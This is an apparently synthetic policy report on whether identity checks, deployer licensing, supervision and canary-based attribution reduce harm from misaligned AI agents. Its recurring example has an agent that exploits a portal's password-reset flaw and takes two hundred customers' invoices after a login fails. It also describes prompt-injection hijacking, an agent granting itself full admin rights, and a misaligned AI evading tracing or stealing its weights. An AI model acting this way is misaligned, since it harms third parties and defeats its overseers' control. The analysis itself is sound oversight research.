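# Whether user vetting and know-your-customer rules retain value against misaligned AI

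## What identity checks do and what changes when the AI causes the harm

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are, judge the risk they pose and keep records of them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. AI companies now check the identity of some customers too, mostly to keep people who mean harm from using powerful systems. But those systems include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using websites, tools and other software, and an agent can do harm that its user never asked for.

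Suppose a bookkeeper passes an AI company's identity checks with her passport and her firm's registration papers, then asks one of the company's agents to fetch last year's invoices from a supplier's web portal. The portal rejects the password she supplied. Instead of reporting this and stopping, the agent uses a flaw in the portal's password-reset page to get in, and downloads the invoices of two hundred other customers along with hers. Everything the AI company had verified about the bookkeeper was true, and further checks would not have given it a reason to refuse her.

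One view of this case is that the identity check achieved almost nothing. Its purpose was to find people with bad intentions, and the bookkeeper had none, so it took some of her time and privacy and protected nobody. The opposing view is that the check helps after the break-in. The supplier has an intruder's traces in its logs but doesn't know whose they are, while the AI company has a session, an account and a verified name. Somebody has to stop the agent, warn the other customers and perhaps pay them, and all of that goes faster if a record connects the act to a person. Both views can be right about different parts of KYC.

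### How KYC works in a bank

McKenzie's *KYC and AML* (anti-money-laundering), an essay on how banks live with these laws, describes KYC as a legal obligation to try to discover a customer's true identity and keep a durable record of it. In practice, this is part of a longer routine of roughly six steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), presents that routine as a model for AI developers.

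1. Identify. The bank collects a name, a home address, a date of birth and an identifying number. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks about its officers and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it, and follows the chain of holding companies until it arrives at human beings.
2. Verify. The bank compares these claims with evidence until it has a "reasonable belief" that they are true, and looks for the name on lists of known or suspected terrorists. A government ID is the usual evidence, but US law seldom prescribes one. Card issuers have long opened accounts by post after a check with a credit bureau.
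3. Rate the risk. An ordinary retail customer gets a light check. A customer with ties to a high-risk country gets a heavier one, which may include a full list of owners and a search of the news for past crimes.
4. Monitor. Staff and software watch for a sudden jump in activity, a change in who owns the account, or connections from a sanctioned country.
5. Keep records of what the customer said and did.
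6. Report anomalies to the authorities.

Strictly, only the identity checks are KYC, and the later steps belong to anti-money-laundering rules in general. Discussions about AI usually include both.

Two of McKenzie's observations about this system also apply to AI. First, US law mostly regulates the process. Its main source, the Bank Secrecy Act, requires a bank to have a documented programme and follow it, but rarely dictates a particular check. Second, the programme can be useful even if it doesn't catch anyone when they open an account. A criminal who opens one usually has to lie on the form, which is potentially a serious crime, and the bank keeps the form for years. A prosecutor who would struggle to prove a complicated fraud can then prove the false statement, which often leads to a plea deal.

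That second mechanism works only if the customer has something to hide. The bookkeeper answered honestly, so her file contains no lie for a prosecutor to use. After the break-in, the file can be useful only for its record of her name, her address and perhaps what she said she wanted the agent for.

User vetting is a wider term than KYC and covers any check on a person or organisation before they get access to an AI system, from a passport scan to a review of the applicant's purpose. Shah and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a developer could ask for a statement of intended use, much as many universities require researchers to submit risky protocols for approval, and then monitor whether the user's queries match it over time. Licensing grants revocable permission to use or deploy a system on conditions such as competence, supervision or insurance, as a driving licence does for cars.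 The distinction matters for innocent users such as the bookkeeper, who can prove who she is without knowing how to limit an agent's permissions. A licence could require her to learn.

BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, describes two places where the AI industry could use such checks. Companies that rent out computing power could check the developers who train models on it, and AI companies could check the people who use the finished models. The bookkeeper faced the second kind of check.

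### Developer, provider, deployer and user

The AI company in the bookkeeper's case is both the developer and the provider. It trained the model, runs it on its own computers, and holds her account and the logs of what the agent did. The bookkeeper is the user because she set the task. She is also the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and controls its settings, tools and permissions, because she connected the agent to a browser and gave it a password. The identity check takes place between the company and the bookkeeper.

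Small changes to the story change who fills each role. If the agent had been a feature of the bookkeeper's accounting software, the software firm would be both the deployer and the AI company's customer. The AI company might then have verified the firm carefully without ever having heard of the bookkeeper. If she had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, there would be no provider to check her identity. An AI company that sets its own agent a task during a test fills all four roles, so it has no separate customer to verify.

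### Four explanations for one break-in

A stranger exploited the supplier's password-reset page and took two hundred customers' invoices. The break-in could have come about in at least four ways, and the supplier's logs would look much the same in each.

The bookkeeper might have wanted a competitor's invoices and told the agent to get them. That would be misuse, which is harm that a user intends and uses the AI to cause. Or she might have been careless, telling the agent to get her invoices whatever it took, switching on every permission and leaving it unattended overnight. She would still count as an innocent user because she did not intend the harm, although a court may judge her more harshly than someone who had set sensible limits.

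A third possibility is that an outsider hijacked the agent. Agents read web pages, emails and documents as they work, and they do not reliably distinguish the text they should process from the instructions they should follow. An attacker can exploit this by planting a command in one of those inputs, a technique known as prompt injection. If an attacker had hidden a line in an invoice telling the agent to collect every file on the portal and send it to an outside address, someone would have intended the harm, but that person would not be the AI company's customer in this transaction. Even a perfect KYC file on the account would identify only the customer, who is one of the attacker's victims.

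None of these things happened in the original case. The bookkeeper gave an ordinary instruction, nobody interfered, and the agent exploited the flaw to finish the task. An AI system is misaligned, in the sense relevant to identity checks, when it pursues aims or takes actions that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as opposed to harm it causes by mistake. They count the system as knowing if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle have predicted the harm. On their definition, the agent was misaligned if it carried on after the portal made clear that it was entering other people's accounts, but it made a mistake if the portal had mislabelled all two hundred sets of invoices as the bookkeeper's own. The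 distinction matters to engineers because the two problems need different fixes. It hardly affects the value of a KYC check, since the customer is innocent in both cases.

### Where Google DeepMind put user vetting

The same paper, published in April 2025, shows why someone might doubt that identity checks help against misaligned AI. Shah and colleagues sort the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from many parties interacting, with no single party at fault). They sort by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the defences depend on it. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment.

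The paper proposes know-your-customer checks as a defense against misuse. Developers would ask people who want dangerous capabilities for government ID, look them up on terrorist lists and in the media, and screen their past queries. Against misalignment, the paper proposes that developers first try to train a model that does not pursue unwanted goals. In case that fails, they should treat the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and restricting what it can reach, as a security team would with an employee who might be a spy. Both sets of proposals include access controls, but those for misalignment apply to the model rather than to customers.

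There is a good argument for this classification. Misalignment, according to the paper, is a property of the AI system itself, so one can in principle judge whether a model is misaligned on a given input by examining the model alone. Judging misuse requires looking at the wider context. It seems to follow that a user's identity is no evidence about whether the model is aligned. If the bookkeeper and a burglar use the same model, learning which of them is typing does not make it any safer.

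I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

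## Screening out bad users and licensing competent ones

How much an identity check loses when users are innocent depends on how much of the harm comes from innocent users in the first place. Let M be the harm that malicious users cause on purpose, and A the harm that misaligned agents cause while working for honest users, both measured as they would be with no check at all. A check blocks a share d of malicious use. It also wrongly refuses a share f of honest use, because some honest people lack the right documents or share a name with someone on a list. The harm left is

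$$(1-d)M + (1-f)A$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm from misuse (M) is 20 and harm from misalignment (A) is 80, and that the check stops 60% of malicious use and refuses 5% of honest use. M falls to 8 and A to 76, so total harm falls from 100 to 84. Four of the 16 points removed come only from turning honest people away, and a lottery that refused 5% of honest applicants would have removed the same 4. If M is instead 80 and A is 20, the same check reduces M to 32 and A to 19, for a total of 51, and 48 of the 49 points removed come from stopping malicious users.

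In the first case, even a flawless check, with d = 1 and f = 0, would leave all 80 points of misalignment. Much of the disagreement about identity checks is therefore about the ratio of A to M.

The formula is crude, partly because it treats A as fixed. Vetting could raise A while lowering M, since AI companies often vet people in order to give them a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that such models carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". On the company's internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only vetted customers can use, completed 95.0%. An honest security tester who passes the check gets an agent that is less likely to hold back from a break-in. That helps when she ordered the break-in, but the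 worry is that the agent will attempt one she didn't order.

The formula also classifies every harm as either misuse or misalignment, but some harms involve both. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the trained parameters). A check that stopped that person would also prevent some misalignment harm. Harm from a hijacked agent fits neither category. Some of the people a provider refuses will go to another provider or download an open-weight model, so part of the harm will still happen. The formula also leaves out the value of records that help someone trace the harm afterwards.

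For innocent users, though, the most important assumption is implicit in f, which is that the honest people who are refused are no riskier than those who get in. That is probably about right for an identity check, since lacking a passport is no sign that someone will give an agent too many permissions. But if a check refused the 5% of honest deployers who run their agents most recklessly, and they accounted for a fifth of all misalignment harm, it would remove 16 points instead of 4. A competence licence is an attempt to build that kind of check.

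### Testing competence instead of intent

Licences for dangerous activities often test both intent and competence. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) mentions gun licences, for which some US states require applicants to pass a firearm safety course and have no felony convictions. The criminal record check is meant to exclude people who might shoot someone on purpose, while the safety course is meant to prevent accidental shootings and would be worth requiring even if no applicant wanted to harm anyone.

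A licence to deploy AI agents could set conditions on competence, supervision, the agent's permissions and insurance, none of which concern intent. In the case of the bookkeeper whose agent broke into a supplier's portal, training might have taught her to expect that an agent with a rejected password will look for another way in. Under a supervision rule, someone would have been watching when the portal rejected the password. A limit on permissions could have confined the agent's browser to the invoice page and so kept it off the password-reset page. Insurance would not have prevented the break-in, but it could have compensated the supplier's other customers, and an insurer that expects to pay such claims has a reason to ask about the other conditions before selling the policy.

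A licensing test is hard to write. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators struggle to set standards for an AI model without knowing its use, because tests before release work best when they resemble how people will use the product, as car crash tests do. This is a bigger problem for licensing general-purpose models than for licensing deployers, who usually have a particular job in mind. A regulator could test a bookkeeper on agents that handle logins and invoices, without including questions about power grids.

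Vetted access can also reduce harm from misalignment simply by keeping the number of deployments small, which means a very large f in the formula. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven partner companies and foundations and more than 40 other organisations, but to practically no other honest users. Its stated reason was misuse. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that wider release needed safeguards against misuse that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. The restriction also limited misaligned behaviour, because if a given share of deployments goes wrong, fifty organisations will produce far fewer accidents than fifty million users. These organisations also had security staff who knew that they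 were handling something dangerous.

However, limiting the number of customers does not limit how much they use the model. The partners used it on some of the world's most important software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The full amount would buy about 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of output at the price Anthropic set for use after the preview.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

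Both companies now run programmes that give vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions on hacking. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The lower tier, Blue, covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and accepts applications from individuals and organisations. The higher tier, Red, covers advanced security assessments and accepts applications only from organisations. Individuals must be at least 18, undergo a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations verify their business details and may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work.

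OpenAI's contract terms, published under the programme's earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber, make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. The customer must report suspected unauthorised use, and OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary, but the terms don't require anyone to supervise an agent.

OpenAI addresses supervision elsewhere, mostly as advice. It strongly encourages customers who use its coding agent to turn on an automated reviewer that examines riskier actions before they run. It also recommends, as best practices, isolating agents from sensitive systems and adding human oversight for higher-risk work. OpenAI's onboarding guide for companies, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, uses the firmest wording. It instructs them to name a runner and a reviewer before the first job and to keep humans in the loop for high-impact findings,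 but OpenAI describes no way of checking that they do. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, presents its questions about identity and professional use as a way to reduce misuse, and OpenAI adds that it does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which added the Mythos models in October 2026, is stricter in some relevant ways. Individuals with a photo ID can apply only for the lowest of its three tiers. The middle and top tiers admit only organisations, with default limits of 75 and 25 users respectively. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. For the middle tier, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outbound network connections. A company's in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves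 each test in advance, and must demonstrate skill through certificates in offensive security, published work or a redacted test report.

The ID and background checks would do nothing about an honest tester whose agent misbehaves. A certificate shows that she can break into systems, which presumably helps her recognise when an agent is breaking into the wrong one, but it doesn't show that she can keep track of an agent for six hours. Advance approval settles which systems she may attack, but the agent may still attack others. The network restriction is the most useful condition, because a firewall that blocks connections to outside systems can stop an agent whatever its user intended, even when she isn't watching. But Anthropic takes the applicant's word that the firewall exists.

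Anthropic comes closest to requiring supervision when a security firm uses the model for clients. The firm's staff must review the finished work before the client receives it, but this review doesn't control what the model does to the systems it is probing.

### Whether a trained deployer would notice

Requiring competence and supervision is worthwhile only if a competent supervisor can catch an agent doing something wrong. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how often people catch it.

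Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. All participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

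Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. This supports a competence test, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But experience with AI agents was not associated with success, so an exam about AI agents in general might test the wrong thing. The bookkeeper, for example, may need to understand password resets more than language models.

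Training might help as well. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Everyone got this feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Alertness also seems to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, supervisors will have trouble staying alert, because a good agent may produce hundreds of correct results between failures.

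A supervisor has to catch plainly dangerous actions as well as buggy code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with its coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it acts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions, and once per session replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 it let through.

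Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces human approval, and testers with no real project at stake may have been careless, so real deployers could do better than 13.6%. But they would have to do much better before a licence could rely on them. Data from real use also count against manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not assign these users to either mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

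Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that we should expect poor supervision. People who approve request after request stop reading them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can follow, and long use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. The paper calls for deployers to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and give them enough practice to keep their skills. A regulator could make each of these measures a licence condition. Such conditions would go well beyond the EU's AI Act, which, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, only requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent personnel. However, neither of the two studies tested rotation or fatigue training, so they don't show how much such conditions would raise the catch rate.

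Deciding beforehand what an agent may do looks more promising than watching it work. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of its plans. This may be partly because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but they are evidently reading the plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and a licence could forbid that mode in risky settings without relying on anyone's attention. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

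In the earlier invented example, screening left 76 points of misalignment harm. A supervisor who caught 13.6% of it would leave about 66 points, while an automated block that caught 89% would leave about 8. Both rates come from obviously dangerous commands, and both controls would miss more harmful steps if those steps looked routine. Still, the large gap suggests that a competence licence should mostly test whether the deployer can choose and configure controls that work when she isn't looking.

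### Whether the deployer is the right party to license

A critic could accept all of this and still object that licensing deployers screens the wrong party. The bookkeeper did not train the model and cannot inspect it. If misalignment is a property of the AI system, the system should be examined and the company that built it should hold the permit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar proposal, in which an independent body would issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. A developer would submit a working agent and a written case for how autonomously it behaves, and the body would check that case with private tests.

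The best reply comes from that same proposal, under which a certificate would lapse if the agent's operating environment changed enough to alter how it behaves. Even a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might open up new tasks, and the developer would then have to apply again. But the deployer is often the one who changes the environment. An agent could pass every test in which the passwords worked and then be deployed by a bookkeeper who had mistyped hers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on the systems that agents would need around them, similarly warns that certifying companies could be ineffective if large numbers of users modify and deploy their own agents. It adds that certifiers may be incompetent or captured by those they certify, which is just as much of a problem for a body that licenses deployers.

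So the objection holds for the model but not for the settings. A deployer's licence can't show that an agent is aligned, and without a separate test of the agent, it would leave her answering for behaviour she can't predict. But it can commit her to keeping the agent within tested conditions. For the bookkeeper, that would mean giving the agent a login that opens only her own account and making sure the agent stops when the login fails.

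## Tracing a harmful act to an account and a person

Suppose nobody put those limits in place, and the bookkeeper's agent has already taken the invoices of two hundred other customers. The supplier wants the agent stopped, the files deleted and someone to pay for the damage. To get all of that, it needs an unbroken chain from the act to a person:

1. The victim notices the act. Someone at the supplier has to see that a visitor misused the password-reset page and downloaded other people's invoices.
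2. Someone finds the provider, the company that runs the model behind the agent.
3. The provider finds the session, the particular run of the agent in which the break-in happened.
4. The session leads to an account. This is usually easy, because providers record model calls against the account that made them.
5. The account leads to a legal person, meaning a human being or a company that the supplier can write to or sue.

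An identity check at sign-up improves only the last step.

### Why nobody holds all the evidence

The supplier's server logged which pages the visitor opened, when, and from which internet address. The AI company logged the text that its model read and wrote. The software that connects the model to the website often runs on the customer's own computer. It turns the model's reply into a click or a web request, then passes the resulting page back to the model as text. So the supplier saw a visitor but not whose model was directing it, and the AI company had no complaint to distinguish this stream of text from the many others it handled.

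In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain why the obvious ways of joining these records tend to fail. An internet address usually leads to a hosting company. Behavioural analysis can show that a visitor was a bot, but not whose bot. Asking the AI company doesn't help unless the victim can describe something the company could search for. A court order has the same problem, because investigators first have to know which provider to approach and roughly which session they want.

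Some of these obstacles are smaller when the user is innocent. The bookkeeper wasn't hiding, and her agent tried to log in with her username shortly before the break-in, perhaps from her office's internet connection. The supplier could call her. But a thief trying to get into her account would have left the same trace, and many agents visit sites where they never log in.

### A marker that both sides can find

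Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two sets of records with a marker they call a canary. Their four-step protocol has five parties: the agent, its operator (called the deployer in this report), the vendor (the provider), the victim, and an authority that does the tracing for the victim.

1. The authority plants a marker in content that the agent is about to read. The simplest marker is a random reference code on a web page or in a message.
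2. The authority notes when the agent read it. It then sends the marker, and a time window around that moment, to every participating provider. The window allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the text that its models read during the window.
4. A provider that finds a match can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can also return the match to the authority for an investigation or a court order.

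If the agent read the code at 14:03, a provider might search every session active between 14:01 and 14:05. The provider runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions. Ordinary users don't have to register their agents in advance, and the authority doesn't have to know which provider is involved, since it can ask all of them.

If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can plant the marker code in the conversation. Otherwise it has to leave the marker somewhere the agent will probably go next, with an alert that records when the agent reads it. If the authority guesses wrong, the marker goes unread and the tracing fails, but no one else comes under suspicion.

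The bookkeeper's agent had finished before anyone knew there was a reason to plant a marker. Under the paper's definition, though, any sufficiently long string that the agent read can serve as a marker if it is unique within the window, so the supplier's invoice numbers might work. The model itself must have read the numbers, which it may not have done if the agent saved the files without opening them. The experiments used planted markers, so it is unknown how well a search would perform with text the agent happened to read.

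### Unintended and intended harm

The protocol treats unintended harm differently from intended harm. Chocron and colleagues divide unintended harm by whether the agent misread its task, the deployer configured it badly, or someone else hijacked it through content it read. They add a separate category for agents that develop goals nobody gave them. The provider should respond differently to a hijacking, but it has to find the account first.

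In all of these cases the deployer has no reason to interfere with tracing, so a plain reference code is enough. A deployer who intends harm might resist, and for those cases the paper develops semantic markers, which are properties of meaning that don't depend on exact wording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. A single marker is too common to identify a session, so the authority plants several, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them.

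The paper predicts that most harmful agent behaviour in the near term will be unintentional, because many deployers will lack the skill to foresee what their agents do. It includes no measurements to support this. If the prediction is right, most harmful acts in the near term will be the easier kind to trace.

The paper classes harm from an agent with its own goals as unintended because the deployer isn't interfering. This assumes the agent isn't interfering either, but a misaligned agent might have its own reasons to avoid being found. Everything a hosted model reads still passes through the provider, so the provider's log is a better place to look than any record the agent keeps of itself.

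### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn exchanges. For web browsing, they planted markers in 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they built an agent on a small open model and gave it fifteen purpose-built security puzzles. They placed the markers in the puzzle servers' responses.

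The search almost always recovered plain codes that reached the model, including every reference code planted in a conversation and every random code planted in a puzzle server's response. The main weakness was that a code might not reach the model, because agents often strip down or summarise a page before the model reads it. When another language model summarised the page, each visible marker charted in the paper still got through more than 60% of the time. Simpler clean-up tools removed almost none of these markers.

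Semantic markers also found most of the marked sessions, but they matched unmarked ones too. These are the results with five planted properties and no resistance from the deployer:

| Setting | Properties that had to match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

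Because a provider searches many sessions at once, even a false-match rate of 1.5% can produce many wrong matches. If 100,000 conversations were active during the window, the search would return about 1,500 wrong ones along with the right one. Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter setting that requires six of nine properties to match. It wrongly matched only 0.20% of conversations, or about 200 in this example, but it found only 79.0% of the marked ones. The output is a ranked list for human reviewers, and nobody should treat a place on it as proof. With a random code, the chance of the same code appearing in somebody else's session is negligible. The random code is therefore better for innocent users, because it is more likely to find the right account and less likely to accuse the wrong one.

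Searching for plain codes should take little compute. The amount depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole archive. In a benchmark on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching tokenised text, as the model reads it, was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. A large provider's window could hold far more than 13,000 sessions, so the claim that the method scales is partly an extrapolation. It's a fairly safe one for plain codes, because a provider can split the search across many machines. Semantic markers take more compute, since the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window.

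The results have other limits. The researchers acted as the provider and didn't search a real company's logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking rests on 150 sessions, so a single error moves it by about 0.7 percentage points. Detection also drops, in some settings sharply, when the deployer resists. The protocol works only for hosted models, because an open-weight model run on someone's own computer leaves no provider log to search.

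Chocron and colleagues also want safeguards against false attribution. Only authorised parties should be able to request a search, each request should leave an auditable record, and someone should review a match before acting on it. They want the matching threshold to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A provider might reasonably pause an agent for an hour on evidence that would be far too weak to justify handing over a customer's name.

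### Where a verified name helps

The provider can stop the agent without knowing the account holder's name, by ending the session or suspending an account it knows only by a number. The agent then loses its model, although the deployer's software may be set up to switch to another provider's. Getting the invoices deleted requires a way to contact the bookkeeper, and a working email address may be enough. To claim compensation from her in court, the supplier needs her legal name and address.

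Some invented numbers show how much verification adds. Let n be the chance that someone notices and reports the act, l the chance that the provider finds the right log, and v the chance that the account leads to a real person. Then

$$P(\text{stop the agent}) = n \times l \qquad P(\text{reach a person}) = n \times l \times v$$

If n is 0.5 and l is 0.9, the chance of stopping the agent is 0.45, with or without an identity check. Suppose an unverified account leads to a real person with probability 0.3 and a verified one with probability 0.9. Verification then triples the chance of reaching a person, from 0.135 to 0.405.

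However, the 0.3 figure applies to a population in which many people hide their identities. Honest customers mostly sign up with their own names and pay with their own cards. If an honest customer's unverified account leads to her with probability 0.8, the chance of reaching her without verification is already 0.36, and verification adds only 0.045 instead of 0.27. So even in tracing, where identity checks look most useful after an accident, much of their value comes from people who would otherwise have lied.

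A passport check at sign-up often misses other problems with honest customers' accounts. The employee who opened the account may have left, a whole team may share one login, or someone else may have taken over the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. In such a case, even accurate identity records point to the wrong person. Keeping the records current, as banks try to do when a business changes owners, would help with departed employees, and monitoring for unusual activity would help with stolen credentials.

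Resellers add another step to the chain. If the bookkeeper's agent came with her accounting software, only the software firm can say which of its customers was using it. If the firm can identify the customer 80% of the time, the 0.405 falls to 0.324. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a related difficulty. Proposals for customer checks on computing power were designed for large, identifiable customers who rent machines for long training runs, but checks on the use of finished models must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software.

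Improving the earlier steps helps both to stop the agent and to reach a person, while verification can help only with the second. If better monitoring raised n from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of stopping the agent would rise from 0.45 to 0.72, and the chance of reaching a person behind a verified account would rise from 0.405 to 0.648.

### How long the logs last

The 0.9 in the example assumes that the provider still has the log. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor abuse of its developer platform for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds.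 Anthropic then deletes the data automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them.

A supplier that discovers the break-in after six weeks may therefore be too late. If a third of all reports came in after deletion, l would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of stopping the agent to 0.30, and the chance of reaching a verified person to 0.27. The provider could still have excellent identity records for every customer but be unable to tell whose account was involved. An early report matters more than a complete one, because both companies' rules let them keep data longer once they have a reason to.

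The log also matters to the bookkeeper, because her prompt and the text the agent read along the way can show whether she ordered the break-in, which her name and address can't. If the log disappears and someone connects her to the break-in in some other way, she loses what may be the best evidence of her innocence, unless she kept a copy.

For some business customers, the provider never keeps these logs. OpenAI offers approved customers "zero data retention", which excludes the content of their prompts and responses from its abuse-monitoring logs. It treats account details, billing records and usage statistics separately, as "system data". So the provider may know who the customer is and that the customer was using a model at the time, but it can't search for a marker in text it didn't keep. Checking these customers' identities more thoroughly wouldn't help the provider link a harmful act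 to an account.

Not every product qualifies for zero retention. OpenAI's agents interface, for example, doesn't, and it stores its working data until someone deletes it. But a customer that builds its own agent around ordinary model calls can qualify. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it says the law requires it to report them. After notifying a customer in writing, it can also withdraw zero retention for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. An agent's break-in might well trigger such a classifier, but a less obvious mistake, such as emailing one client's accounts to another, probably wouldn't.

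OpenAI and Anthropic are both now trying to monitor customers without holding their data. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers have to set up storage that they control. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems check a moving window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and Anthropic sends warnings to the customer without its staff needing to review the traffic. Until that system is ready, some customers can use Anthropic's Fable models, its most capable on general release, for internal business applications with zero data retention.

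Warning the customer makes sense if the customer is innocent, but not if the customer is a criminal. The bookkeeper would want to know at once that her agent had broken into a portal, and she is best placed to delete the files. The arrangement helps the supplier less, because Anthropic's announcement describes searches for signs of misuse by or against its customers and doesn't mention searches at the request of an outside victim. A marker search could still work in principle if automated systems could run it across customers' own storage. Otherwise the authority would have to find out which customers to ask and then ask each one separately.

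There are good reasons to delete logs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. A log that could clear the bookkeeper also contains her clients' invoices. Anthropic developed its new system with more than 100 business customers, many of which, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. Anthropic argues that some retention is necessary because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and checking each exchange alone would miss it. To be useful for tracing an accident, a log has to be kept until the victim complains.

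### From a faulty model to everyone who runs it

Sometimes the provider discovers the problem first. For example, its testers might find that a model tends to break into websites when a password fails. Every customer using that model would be exposed, and most of them wouldn't know.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model without identifying its users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 pm as the time the order arrived, and the company disabled both models for all customers that day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had restored access by 1 July. The government was worried about people bypassing the models'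 safeguards, which is a misuse problem, but withdrawing access would also work on a misaligned model.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too. Identity records would have mattered if the withdrawal had been narrower. Gizmodo reported speculation that the company's new identity checks might let it readmit users who could prove their citizenship. That would have been hard to do properly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that people also reach a model through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes it their requests. Checking the passport of whoever opened a company's account wouldn't reveal the nationality of everyone who uses it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New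 De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the government's wider arrangements as a form of licensing. The licence in that case applies to the model, so losing it affects all users, however careful they are.

Withdrawing the model stops future harm, but the bookkeeper also needs to be told that last month her agent downloaded two hundred strangers' invoices, which are still on her computer. To tell her, the provider needs a record of which accounts used the model and a way to contact their owners.

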